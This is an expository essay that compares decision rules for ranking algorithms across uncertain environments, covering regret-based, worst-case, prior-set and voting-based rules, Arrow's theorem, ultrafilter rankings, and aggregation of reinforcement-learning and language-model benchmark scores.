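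| Median | 30 | 41 | 45 | C |
| Geometric mean | 38.2 | 41 | 33.3 | B |

Leonid Hurwicz suggested a less pessimistic version of maximin in 1951. His rule gives weight h to an algorithm's best payoff and 1 − h to its worst. A scores 30 + 70h, B scores 41 and C scores 10 + 35h, so A overtakes B when h is more than 11/70. C cannot win because A's best and worst payoffs are both higher.

*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) sorts each option's payoffs from worst to best and gives each position its own weight. Putting all the weight on the lowest position gives maximin, putting it all on the middle one gives the median, and equal weights give the ordinary average. Because the weights apply to positions rather than environments, Environment 1, which gives A its best payoff and C its worst, can count heavily for one algorithm and hardly at all for the other.

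### What the rules assume about weights and payoffs

Maximin and minimax regret don't depend on how likely each environment is, but the median and the geometric mean do. The scores above weight the five environments equally. If environment 1 had more than half the weight, the median would be 100 for A and 10 for C.

The rules also differ in how payoffs must compare across environments. This table shows whether two changes, made to every algorithm's payoff in a single environment, can alter the ranking:

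| Rule | Adding the same amount | Multiplying by the same positive number |
|---|---|---|
| Average | No | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes |
| Median | Yes | Yes |
| Geometric mean | Yes | No |

For example, suppose every algorithm's payoff increases by 20 in each of environments 2 to 5. A's lowest payoff rises to 50, while B's stays at 41, so A becomes the maximin choice. The regrets do not change.

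*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes planners deciding how much electricity-generating capacity Britain should build. In some scenarios the country also pays for hydrogen infrastructure, whatever the planners decide. Those costs could determine a worst-case ranking, but they cancel out of regret. The paper also compares the two rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs between 0 and 1. Choosing by worst cost led to an average cost of 0.343, and choosing by worst regret led to 0.329.

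The geometric mean is useful when payoffs have different units in different environments, because changing a unit multiplies every algorithm's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. But it needs a meaningful zero. A single payoff of zero makes the score zero, and negative payoffs make the score meaningless. Adding 100 to every payoff in the example raises A's geometric mean to 141.7 and B's to 141, so A overtakes B.

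Ranking by geometric mean is the same as ranking by the average logarithm of the payoff, which is expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. Maximin is also a limiting case of expected utility. Anderson and Zachary consider the utility function 1 − e^(−kz) for a payoff z. As k grows, aversion to risk becomes extreme, and the worst environment dominates the expected utility however small its nonzero probability.

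### Expected regret and expected comparative utility

Averaging regrets instead of taking the largest does not produce a new ranking. If best(E) is the highest payoff in environment E, then

expected regret of X = Σ w(E) · best(E) − Σ w(E) · u(X, E)

The first sum is the same for every algorithm, and the second is the expected-utility score. With equal weights, the first sum is 56, so the expected regrets are 56 − 44 = 12 for A, 56 − 41 = 15 for B and 56 − 38 = 18 for C.

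Robert (2024), in *Expected comparative utility theory*, changes the baseline. He compares each option with the best of the *other* options, so the leading option in an environment gets credit for its lead instead of a zero. The average of these differences is the option's expected comparative utility:

| Algorithm | Environment 1 | Environments 2–5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 − 41 = 59 | 30 − 45 = −15 | −0.2 |
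| B | 41 − 100 = −59 | 41 − 45 = −4 | −15 |
| C | 10 − 100 = −90 | 45 − 41 = 4 | −14.8 |

A still comes first, but C now ranks above B, although B has the higher average payoff.

Robert argues that choosing an option means giving up the best alternative, so an option's lead over that alternative measures how worthy it is of being chosen. An option worth 100 leads by 200 if the best alternative is worth −100, but by only 1 if the best alternative is worth 99. Robert thinks the option is more worthy of being chosen in the first case. Ordinary regret doesn't reflect this difference, because the best option has zero regret in both cases.

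Robert also appeals to what Ralph Wedgwood calls Gandalf's principle. People who know what the world is like can choose by comparing the options within it, without knowing whether it is nice or nasty. Robert wants choices under uncertainty to respect the same idea. But ranking by expected utility already does, since making an environment nicer by the same amount for every algorithm doesn't change the ranking.

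A more serious problem is that the rule counts the gap between the best option and the runner-up twice, once as a gain for the best option and once as a loss for the runner-up. In environment 1, A is 59 ahead of B in payoff but 118 ahead in comparative utility. This puts compromise options at a disadvantage. If environment 1 has a weight of 1/7, B has the highest expected payoff, 41 against 40 for each of the others. But B has the lowest expected comparative utility, −11.9 against −4.4 for A and −9.4 for C, because it isn't the best option in any environment. Robert accepts such results. In his example, a walker unsure about the weather should prepare fully for rain or fully for sun, even though an option in between has a higher expected utility.

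Robert conjectures that his rule and expected utility agree over long runs of independent, identical choices. The 1/7 example contradicts this. Over 1,000 independent draws, always running B would earn about 41,000, while following his rule would mean always running A and earning about 40,000.

Comparative utility also depends on which options are present. Robert reports an objection from Paul Bartha about an assassin who must choose between poison and a dagger without knowing which of three equally likely venues the target will visit. The poison is worth 12, 6 and 6 in the three venues, and the dagger is worth 3, 12 and 12, so the dagger wins. Then the assassin finds a second, clumsier dagger worth 3, 11 and 12. This removes most of the first dagger's lead, and the poison wins. Robert replies that his argument is strong enough to make the verdict acceptable. To stop people from manipulating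 a choice with invented options, he suggests ignoring outcomes whose probability is close to zero, but each venue here has a probability of one third. Anyone comparing decision theories would run into the same problem, because the theories come in many slightly different versions.

### How extra entrants change minimax regret

Suppose a fourth algorithm, D, gets 100 in environment 2 and nothing anywhere else. Its average payoff is only 20, but it raises the best payoff in environment 2 from 45 to 100, which increases everyone else's regret there. If D got 140 in environment 2 instead, the result would change again:

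| Entrants | A's largest regret | B's | C's | D's | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 15 | 59 | 90 | – | A |
| D added, with 100 in environment 2 | 70 | 59 | 90 | 100 | B |
| D added, with 140 in environment 2 | 110 | 99 | 95 | 100 | C |

Including D can change which of the other options wins, even though D itself never wins. Some voting rules have a similar weakness. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is strictly the best in some scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable extra option. They warn that firms competing for public projects could exploit this. They give the example of Britain's National Grid, which uses the rule each year to decide which network improvements to start.

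Comparing algorithms in pairs does not solve the problem, because the results can form a cycle. Suppose P gets 3, 1 and 0 in three environments, Q gets 0, 3 and 1, and R gets 1, 0 and 3. When only P and Q are compared, P's largest regret is 2 and Q's is 3, so P wins. In the same way, Q beats R, and R beats P.

Using some other function of the regrets does not stop a change to one option from reversing the order of two others, unless the rule is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary show this for rules that minimise a continuous, non-decreasing function of an option's regrets when there are at least three options.

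Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the rest. Manski replies that breaking this principle matters only for its effect on welfare. A unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated, so the decision-maker does not end up with something plainly worse. D's payoff is also arguably informative, since it shows that an algorithm can get 100 in environment 2.

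Minimax regret still satisfies a weaker principle, that adding options that are never strictly the best should not change the choice among the old ones. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts this principle as an axiom for minimax regret, following earlier work by Jörg Stoye. D affects the result only because it is the best in environment 2.

### Milnor's axioms

Milnor tested four rules against ten axioms in the 1954 version of *Games Against Nature*. The rules were equal weights, maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret. All four satisfy six of the axioms:

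- The rule ranks all the options, without cycles.
- The order in which one lists the options and environments does not matter.
- An option that does better in every environment ranks higher.
- If one option ranks above another throughout a sequence of problems whose payoffs approach some limit, the order is not reversed at the limit.
- Changing the unit or zero point of the whole utility scale does not matter.
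- Adding a dominated option does not change the order of the others.

The rules differ on the other four:

| Axiom | Equal weights | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Row adjunction*: adding any option leaves the order of the others unchanged | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies | Breaks |
| *Column linearity*: adding the same amount to every payoff in one environment changes nothing | Satisfies | Breaks | Breaks | Satisfies |
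| *Column duplication*: adding a copy of an environment changes nothing | Breaks | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| *Convexity*: if two options tie, an even random mixture of them ranks at least as high | Satisfies | Satisfies | Breaks | Satisfies |

Milnor also proved that equal weighting is the only rule that satisfies row adjunction and column linearity together with the first three axioms in the list. Equal weighting violates column duplication, so no rule satisfies all ten axioms.

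In the running example, the result can depend on how finely one describes the environments. Splitting each of environments 2 to 5 into two identical copies gives nine environments, so environment 1 has a weight of 1/9. C then has the highest average, 41.1, and A has the lowest, 37.8. Merging environments 2 to 5 into one instead makes A the winner under the median, with 65 against 41 for B and 27.5 for C.

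Critics often treat this as the decisive objection to equal weights. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that it would rule out every plausible alternative as well. His proof uses three options:

| Option | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If only X and Y are available, environments 2 and 3 are copies of each other. Merging them leaves X with scores of 2 and 1 and Y with scores of 1 and 2, so by symmetry X and Y tie. Y and Z also tie, since swapping environments 1 and 3 turns Y into Z. If adding an option never changes how two others compare, and ties are transitive, then X and Z must tie too, even though Z dominates X.

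Maximin avoids the contradiction by giving up full dominance. All three options have a lowest payoff of 1, so they tie. Hurwicz's rule also breaks full dominance, and minimax regret breaks both full dominance and row adjunction. Milnor's axioms require only that an option rank higher if it does better in *every* environment.

Even with that weaker requirement, insisting on column duplication severely limits the information a rule can use. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains a theorem by Hurwicz that a rule can use only each option's best and worst payoffs if it ranks consistently, respects weak dominance, treats environments symmetrically and does not depend on how finely one divides them. C would therefore have to rank below A, whether it got its 45 in one environment or in a thousand.

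### Regret over time

One way to stop extra entrants from affecting regret is to measure it against the best that any possible policy could do in the environment. This also suits algorithms that learn. Even a good learner makes mistakes while it works out which environment it is in, so one test is whether its average regret per step shrinks towards zero in every environment of some class. This test requires no weights on the environments.

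In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a strategy that opens by cooperating, identifies its opponent and then plays the best response has zero regret against Grim. Against Always Defect it loses 1 point in the first round and nothing afterwards, so its average regret over T rounds is 1/T. A strategy that opens by defecting fails the test because Grim then defects in every later round. The strategy gets about 1 point a round when it could have had 2.

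Now suppose the class also includes an opponent called Contrarian. From the second round on, Contrarian always cooperates with a player who opened by defecting and always defects against one who opened by cooperating. A player who opens by defecting can then earn 3 points a round, while one who opens by cooperating can earn only 1. If a strategy opens by cooperating with probability p, its average regret in a long game approaches at least 2p against Contrarian and 1 − p against Grim. The larger of these is always at least 2/3, so no strategy can pass the test for this class.

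Grim and Contrarian are both *traps*, environments in which one wrong move does permanent damage. An agent usually learns by trying things, but here it finds out which move was wrong only after making it. If a class contains opposing traps like these, no algorithm has vanishing average regret in every environment in the class. One can leave traps out of the class, but a machine that might destroy something irreplaceable will face them in use. A prior does settle the opening move, because its weights on Grim and Contrarian determine which risk is worse.

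Averages over an unlimited future can also reward the wrong thing. In the comments on Finnveden's post, Vanessa Kosoy points out that if an agent mostly cares about the next thousand years, its success a million years from now matters little. She therefore studies what happens as the agent's discount factor approaches 1 and it cares about an ever longer future, rather than what eventually happens under a fixed discount.

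### Worst cases over a set of priors

Using a set of priors is a compromise between using a single prior and using none. *Maxmin expected utility* scores each algorithm by its lowest expected payoff under any prior in the set. This score is ordinary expected utility if the set contains only one prior, and the algorithm's lowest payoff, as in maximin, if the set contains every possible prior.

Suppose again that the weight on environment 1 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.2, with the other environments sharing the rest equally. The lowest expected payoff is 37 for A, 41 for B and 38 for C, so maxmin expected utility ranks B first. Minimizing the highest expected regret over the same priors puts A first, because that regret is 13.5 for A, 15 for B and 18 for C. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that adding or removing options can change the order under regret, but not under maxmin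 expected utility.

Kosoy uses something like this because an agent's hypotheses may not include the true description of its environment. An environment that contains a powerful predictor, for example, can be more complex than the agent itself. She proposes that agents learn *incomplete models*, which describe some features of the environment and leave the rest open. The agent judges each model by the payoff it can guarantee if the model is true, whatever happens in the part left open. She and Alexander Appel later developed this approach into *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory in which sets of probability distributions replace single ones and the agent maximises its worst expected payoff over a set.

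Kosoy illustrates the idea with a repeated blackmail problem. In each round a house may get termites, and a blackmailer who can predict the agent may send a letter demanding money. The blackmailer ensures that an agent who pays always finds the house free of termites. Paying does not prevent termites, but the agent will never observe anything that contradicts the belief that it does.

Suppose termites appear in a tenth of the rounds and cost 100. Under one incomplete model, this frequency is the same whether or not a letter comes and whether or not the agent pays, so an agent that always refuses can guarantee an average of −10 a round. Under another, paying prevents termites, but a letter may never come. Without a letter the agent has nothing to pay, so it can guarantee only −100. The agent therefore acts on the first model and learns to refuse.

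Abram Demski doubted that this would work as well when the agent meets a weak predictor in a repeated Newcomb's problem. He worried that the agent might settle on taking both boxes, or might keep switching, because a model predicting a higher payoff for the other choice would look attractive whichever choice the agent settled on.

### Whether implausible environments should decide

Worst-case rules make most sense when somebody is choosing the environment to hurt the agent, or when people who must agree on a decision cannot agree on a prior. Manski adds that Bayesians have long disagreed about which prior to use when evidence is scarce, and that the choice affects decisions. Anderson and Zachary mention that these rules also appeal to governments, which must avoid any suspicion of favouring one firm over another and so prefer a clear procedure without probabilities that could be disputed.

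Bayesians reply that these rules let absurd possibilities decide the ranking. Suppose we add a sixth environment with a probability of one in a billion, in which A scores 3, B scores 2 and C scores 1. Maximin now ranks A first, B second and C third because of these tiny differences. The minimax regret ranking doesn't change, because the largest regret in the new environment is only 2. But if A and B instead score 0 there and C scores 1,000, minimax regret ranks C first, because C's largest regret is 90 while A and B each have a regret of 1,000 in an environment that still has a probability of one in a billion.

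Maximin can also make evidence useless. Savage called it "ultrapessimistic" and complained that in some cases no amount of experiment would change what people do under it. Manski confirms this for clinical trials. Suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients, and a new one might cure any proportion. A doctor who always uses the old treatment has an expected cure rate of 50% in the worst case. A doctor who would switch after some promising trial result might get that result by luck when the new treatment cures only 40%, so this doctor's worst case is below 50%. Maximin therefore favours ignoring the trial. Minimax regret does not, because refusing a treatment that cures everyone has a regret of 50 percentage points. Manski reports that in common trials with balanced groups, minimax regret comes close to choosing whichever treatment did better.

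Avoiding probabilities also makes the list of environments more important. Anderson and Zachary show that at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice when a decision consists of setting n quantities and the costs or regrets are suitably well behaved. A planner who sets two quantities and studies fifty scenarios could therefore find that three of them determine the choice, and the decision to include those three can be as arbitrary as the probabilities the planner avoided.

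These rules can still amount to weighting the environments. By Wald's complete class results, an undominated choice is usually optimal under some prior. In the example, a designer who may randomise can minimise the largest regret, to about 12.6, by running A with probability 11/14 and B with probability 3/14. That mixture is also optimal for someone who puts a weight of 11/70 on environment 1. A Bayesian can question acting on that weight, since it comes from the payoffs and not from evidence about how common the environment is. Without randomisation, an undominated choice may not be optimal under any prior. For example, if B scored 39 everywhere instead of 41, maximin would still rank it first, but no weights would give it the highest average.

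Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners compromise by limiting the set of priors so that extreme scenarios must be less likely than the core scenarios they resemble. In the example, one could cap the weight on the sixth environment at 0.001 and let environment 1 have between 0.1 and 0.2 of the remaining weight. In the version where A gets 3, B gets 2 and C gets 1, the lowest expected payoffs are then about 37 for A, 41 for B and 38 for C, so B is first again. But defending the cap requires a judgement about how likely the disaster is.

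## Counting wins instead of adding payoffs

The rules in the previous sections all use the size of each payoff, and most of them need payoffs from different environments to share a unit. One way to avoid this is to rank the algorithms by payoff within each environment, then combine these rankings into one with a voting rule, treating each environment as a voter.

### Environments as voters

In the table of algorithms A, B and C, the order from best to worst is A, B, C in environment 1 and C, B, A in the other four. The simplest voting rule counts first places. *Pairwise majority* compares two algorithms at a time and favours the one that does better in more environments. The *Borda count*, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781, gives an algorithm one point for each rival it beats in each environment.

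| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Rivals beaten by a majority | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Borda count | 2 | 5 | 8 |

C wins under all three rules. Pairwise majority and the Borda count also put A last, which reverses the order of the equally weighted averages (44 for A, 41 for B and 38 for C).

Voting does not need a common payoff scale. If we measure environment 1 in cents instead of dollars, or replace its payoffs with their logarithms, the order there is still A, B, C. An average would change, because rescaling one environment has the same effect as changing its weight.

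The drawback is that A's lead of 90 over C in environment 1 counts no more than C's lead of 15 over A in environment 2. C would win by the same margin even if A's payoff in environment 1 were a million. Counting wins is reasonable for someone who only cares how often one algorithm beats another, such as a league organiser, but not for someone who receives the payoffs.

The two methods can give very different results for decision theories. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is perfect, a follower of timeless decision theory gets $1,000,000 and a follower of CDT gets $1,000. In the first problem that drnickbone designed against timeless decision theory, its follower gets $1,000,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,001,000. Each theory therefore has one win. If we added a second problem like drnickbone's, CDT would win two of the three, although its average payoff would be only about $668,000, compared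 with $1,000,000 for timeless decision theory.

Voting also requires weights, since giving each environment one vote weights them equally. But its result is less sensitive to the weights than the result of averaging. C wins under all three voting rules whenever environment 1 has less than half the weight, and A wins on first places and pairwise majorities whenever environment 1 has more than half. Under averaging, the winner changes at a weight of about 0.114 and again at about 0.157.

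### How extra entrants change the Borda count

Suppose someone enters four more algorithms. Their payoffs are 20, 25, 30 and 35 in environment 1, and 32, 34, 36 and 38 in each of the others. B dominates all four. With seven entrants, the best algorithm in an environment now gets 6 points and the worst gets 0:

| Algorithm | Points in environment 1 | Points in each of environments 2–5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
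| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 24 |

B has overtaken C, although neither algorithm's payoffs have changed and the newcomers are clearly worse than B. The newcomers would not affect the order under minimax regret, because none of them is the best in any environment. With three newcomers instead of four, B and C would tie at 20.

Some economists think a voting rule should respond to entrants in this way. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that a rule should be able to reflect how strongly voters prefer one option to another. He proposes a weaker independence requirement, which lets a third option affect the order of two others only by moving into or out of the space between them in a voter's ranking (Marginal Revolution, *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting*, 2025). He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies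 this requirement together with several other axioms. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, examines what other rules are possible when independence is relaxed.

The number of places between two algorithms depends on which other algorithms are included. In the example, the newcomers fall between B and C only in environment 1, where they increase B's lead from one place to five. That increase seems to match the payoffs, since B leads C by 31 in environment 1 and trails by only 4 elsewhere. But if the four newcomers instead got between 41 and 45 in environments 2 to 5 and less than 10 in environment 1, C would beat B by 28 points to 9, even though B's and C's payoffs hadn't changed. Counting places may be the best available way to measure how strongly human voters prefer one option to another, because their preferences are hard to compare. We can compare payoffs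 directly if they already have a common unit.

Counting first places has a different problem when new algorithms are added. Suppose three near-copies of C enter, and each comes first in a different one of environments 2 to 4. C then has only one first place, the same as A.

### A majority cycle

Pairwise majority avoids both problems because the contest between two algorithms never involves a third. But it may not produce a ranking. The three algorithms that formed a cycle under pairwise regret in the previous section also form one under majority voting:

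| Algorithm | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 3 |

P beats R in environments 1 and 2, R beats Q in environments 1 and 3, and Q beats P in environments 2 and 3. Whichever algorithm we choose, another one does better in most environments. This cycle runs opposite to the one under regret. All three tie on average payoff and on Borda count.

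The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. An option that beats every other option by a majority is called a *Condorcet winner*. C is the Condorcet winner in the main example, with or without the four extra entrants, but there is none among P, Q and R.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that these faults are not peculiar to the rules above. Suppose there are at least three algorithms and a finite number of environments, at least two. We want a procedure that takes the order of the algorithms in each environment and returns an overall ranking. Adapted to environments, the conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) are:

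- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of orders.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: an algorithm that does better than another in every environment ranks above it.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single environment such that whichever algorithm does better there always ranks higher.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of two algorithms depends only on which of them does better in each environment.

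No procedure satisfies all five conditions. The Borda count and counting first places both violate independence, and pairwise majority violates social ordering. Ranking algorithms by their results in environment 1 alone satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship.

The theorem does not apply to averaging, because averaging uses the size of payoffs as well as their order. Arrow excluded sizes because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. That reason is weaker when the "voters" are environments and all the payoffs come from one designer's utility function. The theorem therefore restricts only people who cannot put payoffs on a common scale.

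Another option is to give up unrestricted domain. Majority voting among an odd number of environments produces no cycles if the orders are *single-peaked*, meaning we can line up the algorithms so that in each environment one algorithm does best and the others do worse the further they are from it on either side. The main example meets this condition with the line A, B, C, because A does best in environment 1 and C does best in the others. Among any three algorithms on such a line, the middle one never comes last. P, Q and R each come last in some environment, so no such line exists for them.

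### Infinitely many environments

Arrow's theorem assumes a finite number of voters, but many of the populations in earlier sections are infinite. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander uses this difference to compare deterministic agents over an infinite list of deterministic environments. The method designates some sets of environments as decisive. Agent X ranks above agent Y if the environments where X earns more reward form a decisive set. The decisive sets must form an *ultrafilter*, which has four properties:

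- The empty set is not decisive.
- Any set that contains a decisive set is decisive.
- The environments that two decisive sets have in common form a decisive set.
- For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is decisive.

It follows that for any two agents X and Y, exactly one of these is true: X ranks higher, Y ranks higher, or they tie. The third property prevents cycles. If X beats Y on one decisive set and Y beats Z on another, then X beats Z wherever the two sets overlap, and the third property makes that overlap decisive. Majorities lack this property. P beats R in environments 1 and 2, and R beats Q in environments 1 and 3, but the two sets share only environment 1, which is not a majority of the three.

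With a finite number of environments, the same property makes one of them a dictator. The environments common to all the decisive sets form a decisive set, so there is at least one. Suppose there were two, E and F. By the fourth property, either E alone is decisive or the set of all environments except E is decisive. In the first case, F is not in every decisive set, and in the second, E is not. So only one environment is in every decisive set, and it decides every comparison.

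An infinite list also allows *free* ultrafilters, in which no single environment is decisive. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann proved in 1972 that, with infinitely many voters, each rule that respects unanimity and independence corresponds to an ultrafilter and is a dictatorship exactly when that ultrafilter is not free. Alexander's comparators can therefore produce a ranking that has no dictator and does not change when new agents enter. Alexander notes that other solutions might exist, because an environment's votes in different comparisons are not independent of one another, but expects such solutions to be hard to find.

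A free ultrafilter avoids a dictator, but no finite set of environments can be decisive under it. If one were, the argument about E and F would make one of its members decisive too. So X could do worse than Y in the first billion environments and still rank higher, and no test that anyone could finish would affect the ranking. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but no one can exhibit one. Alexander accepts that the comparators are useless for concrete calculations. They are meant for proving how the rank of one agent relates to the rank of another built from it.

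One such result concerns teams. Let A + B be an agent that acts as A if its first observation is an even number and as B if it is odd. Alexander proves that if A ranks above A′ and B ranks above B′, then A + B ranks above A′ + B′. This can fail under averaging. Suppose that environments with even and odd first observations are equally common, and the agents get these payoffs:

| Agent | Even | Odd | Average |
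|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| A′ | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| B′ | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| A + B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A′ + B′ | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each member of the first team has a much higher average than its counterpart, but the first team does worse because it uses each member where that member is weak.

The ultrafilter avoids this result rather bluntly. Either the even environments are decisive or the odd ones are, so a team always ties with one of its members. It gets no credit for using two specialists exactly where each excels. Alexander also considers teams that wait until their members would act differently before choosing which to follow. These teams also tie with one of their members, so one team ranks above another if both its members rank above both of the other's.

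Two further results concern agents that quit once they have earned enough. Both assume that an agent can skip a turn for a reward of zero. Suppose no single reward exceeds 1 and agent A ranks above agent B. If B would tie with a version of itself that quits after earning a total of r, then A can quit after earning r + 1 and still rank above B. If rewards are never negative, quitting never raises an agent's rank. But if rewards can be negative, an agent that quits with a positive total may do better than one that continues. Alexander concludes that the ranking should then depend on how much we dislike risk.

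The comparators, like ordinary votes, ignore the size of a win. Alexander defends this by pointing out that for every environment, there is an otherwise identical one with rewards 10,000 times larger and another with rewards 100,000 times smaller. This is a good defense if the units of reward are arbitrary, but it gives a designer with a definite utility function no reason to ignore the size of a win.

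### Putting benchmark scores on one scale

Researchers who test artificial agents must also choose between adding scores and counting wins. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, often scored in unrelated units. Atari games, for example, have very different scoring systems.

A common solution is to divide each score by a reference score, such as a human player's. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, warn that averages of such ratios can put algorithms in any order, depending on the reference. Suppose X scores 1 and 4 in two environments and Y scores 2 in both. If we divide by X's scores, Y averages 1.25 and X averages 1. Dividing by Y's scores swaps these averages. The geometric mean gives a tie either way, but Jordan and colleagues note that it still treats equal changes in the score as equally difficult to achieve.

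Another method converts each score into a percentile of a reference algorithm's results. A run that scores at least as well as 80% of the reference algorithm's runs gets 0.8. This measure lies between counting wins and adding scores. It ignores the original units, but a run earns more for beating the reference algorithm's best runs than for beating only its worst.

The weights on environments and reference algorithms come from a game. One player chooses an algorithm to maximise the normalised score, and the other chooses an environment and a reference algorithm to minimise it. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and the second player's strategy gives the weights. This is meant to stop an algorithm from ranking first merely because the benchmark contains many environments that suit it.

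Jordan and colleagues used this method to compare 11 reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards by trial and error, in 15 simple environments. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times in each environment with randomly drawn settings, to find out which algorithms work well without expert tuning. Two algorithms that adapt their own learning rates, Sarsa-Parl2 and Q-Parl2, scored 0.462 and 0.437. The next best scored 0.158. Even after 1.65 million runs, the 95% confidence intervals were only narrow enough to separate the top two from the other nine, not to rank the algorithms within either group.

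We can apply a similar game to the payoffs of A, B and C. The second player chooses weights that make the best algorithm's average as low as possible. The minimum is 41, reached with any weight on environment 1 from 4/35 to 11/70. *Nash averaging*, which David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the most even equilibrium weights, which here put 11/70 on environment 1. A and B then tie at 41, and C, which won every vote, comes last with 39.5. These weights depend entirely on the payoffs of the algorithms being compared.

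Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, found the same dependence when they applied Nash averaging to eight agents that had played 54 Atari games. With raw scores, the method would have put all the weight on a skiing game with very large negative scores. After they rescaled every game to run from 0 to 1, only four games had any weight, and four agents tied for first place. When they added a human player and an agent that acts at random, four games again had all the weight, but only one of them was among the original four. The human joined the tie for first place, and one of the earlier leaders dropped out.

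Weights from a game also make the results less certain, because the weights must be estimated from noisy scores. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested this with eight algorithms and 14 environments. With 100 runs of each algorithm in each environment, the average 95% confidence interval was about 0.183 wide under game weights and 0.150 wide under equal weights. They add that published comparisons often use five runs or fewer.

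### Voting on benchmark results

Lanctot and colleagues recommend treating tasks as voters instead. They applied nine voting rules to the Atari results without rescaling the scores. The agent Rainbow was the Condorcet winner and came first under all nine. Only A3C changed its place relative to the other agents. It came second when they counted first places, because it won many games outright, but fifth under the Borda count.

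This agreement did not mean that the games were alike, since all 54 of them put the agents in a different order. The rules simply had a clear winner to find. Where there isn't one, it helps to know which properties a rule guarantees. Lanctot and colleagues consider three:

- *Condorcet consistency*: a Condorcet winner always comes first.
- *Clone consistency*: adding near-copies of an agent does not change the result.
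- *Population consistency*: if two separate groups of tasks have the same winner, it also wins when we combine them.

No rule that always returns a definite winner can have both the first and third properties. The only tested method with all three, *maximal lotteries*, returns probabilities instead. It assigns each agent a probability so that no other set of probabilities beats it by expected margin of votes. In the main example, C gets a probability of 1, and in the cycle of P, Q and R, each gets one third. Like Nash averaging, this method solves a game, but both players choose agents and every task's vote still counts.

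*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that a small shift in the mixture of voters can still change the probabilities sharply, even if every pairwise majority stays the same. It proposes choosing the probabilities with the best worst case over a set of plausible mixtures, similar to the sets of priors in the previous section.

Many evaluators use Elo ratings, which come from chess. Elo gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A 400-point lead means a predicted win rate of about 91%. Suppose the seven algorithms in the Borda example all play each other once in each environment. If we fit such a model to all the results, it ranks the algorithms by their total wins. B therefore comes first with 25 wins, although C beats every rival in four of the five environments.

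Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, a method they first released in 2024, designed ratings that avoid this failure. They look for the ranking that contradicts as few of the pairwise results as possible. In the example with three algorithms, the order C, B, A contradicts only three of the 15 results, all in environment 1. With many agents, finding the best order exactly is too slow, so the method gives each agent a rating θ and adjusts the ratings gradually. Whenever agent a has beaten agent b, the ratings incur a penalty of

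1 / (1 + e^((θ(a) − θ(b))/τ))

This penalty is close to 0 if a's rating is far above b's and close to 1 if it is far below. τ determines how sharply the penalty changes in between. Lanctot and colleagues prove that if there is a Condorcet winner, the ratings with the lowest total penalty rank it first.

They tested the method on 865 collections of rankings from a public archive. On a scale from 0 (identical rankings) to 1 (opposite rankings), its average distance from the best possible ranking was at most 0.043. In simulated tournaments, it recovered the true order better than the alternatives when at least 59% of the results were missing. They also applied it to 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, played by 52,958 people. The method's ranking fitted held-out games better than Elo or the earlier voting methods did. In the 2023 work on the same games, the Borda count had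 predicted results significantly worse than Elo, while counting majority wins had done better, so the choice of voting rule matters.

### Cycles and reversals among language models

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problems behind Arrow's theorem are common in real benchmarks. It examines results for 23 older language models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The voters are measures of performance, such as accuracy, speed and length of output. In formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of these three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. The paper reports such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, found by searching sets of three measures.

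Ranking by average place avoids cycles, but the order of two algorithms can depend on which others are included. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them, dropped Claude 3 Opus to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it put another place between those two on speed, just as the four newcomers widened the gap between B and C. The researchers found such reversals in 44 subjects.

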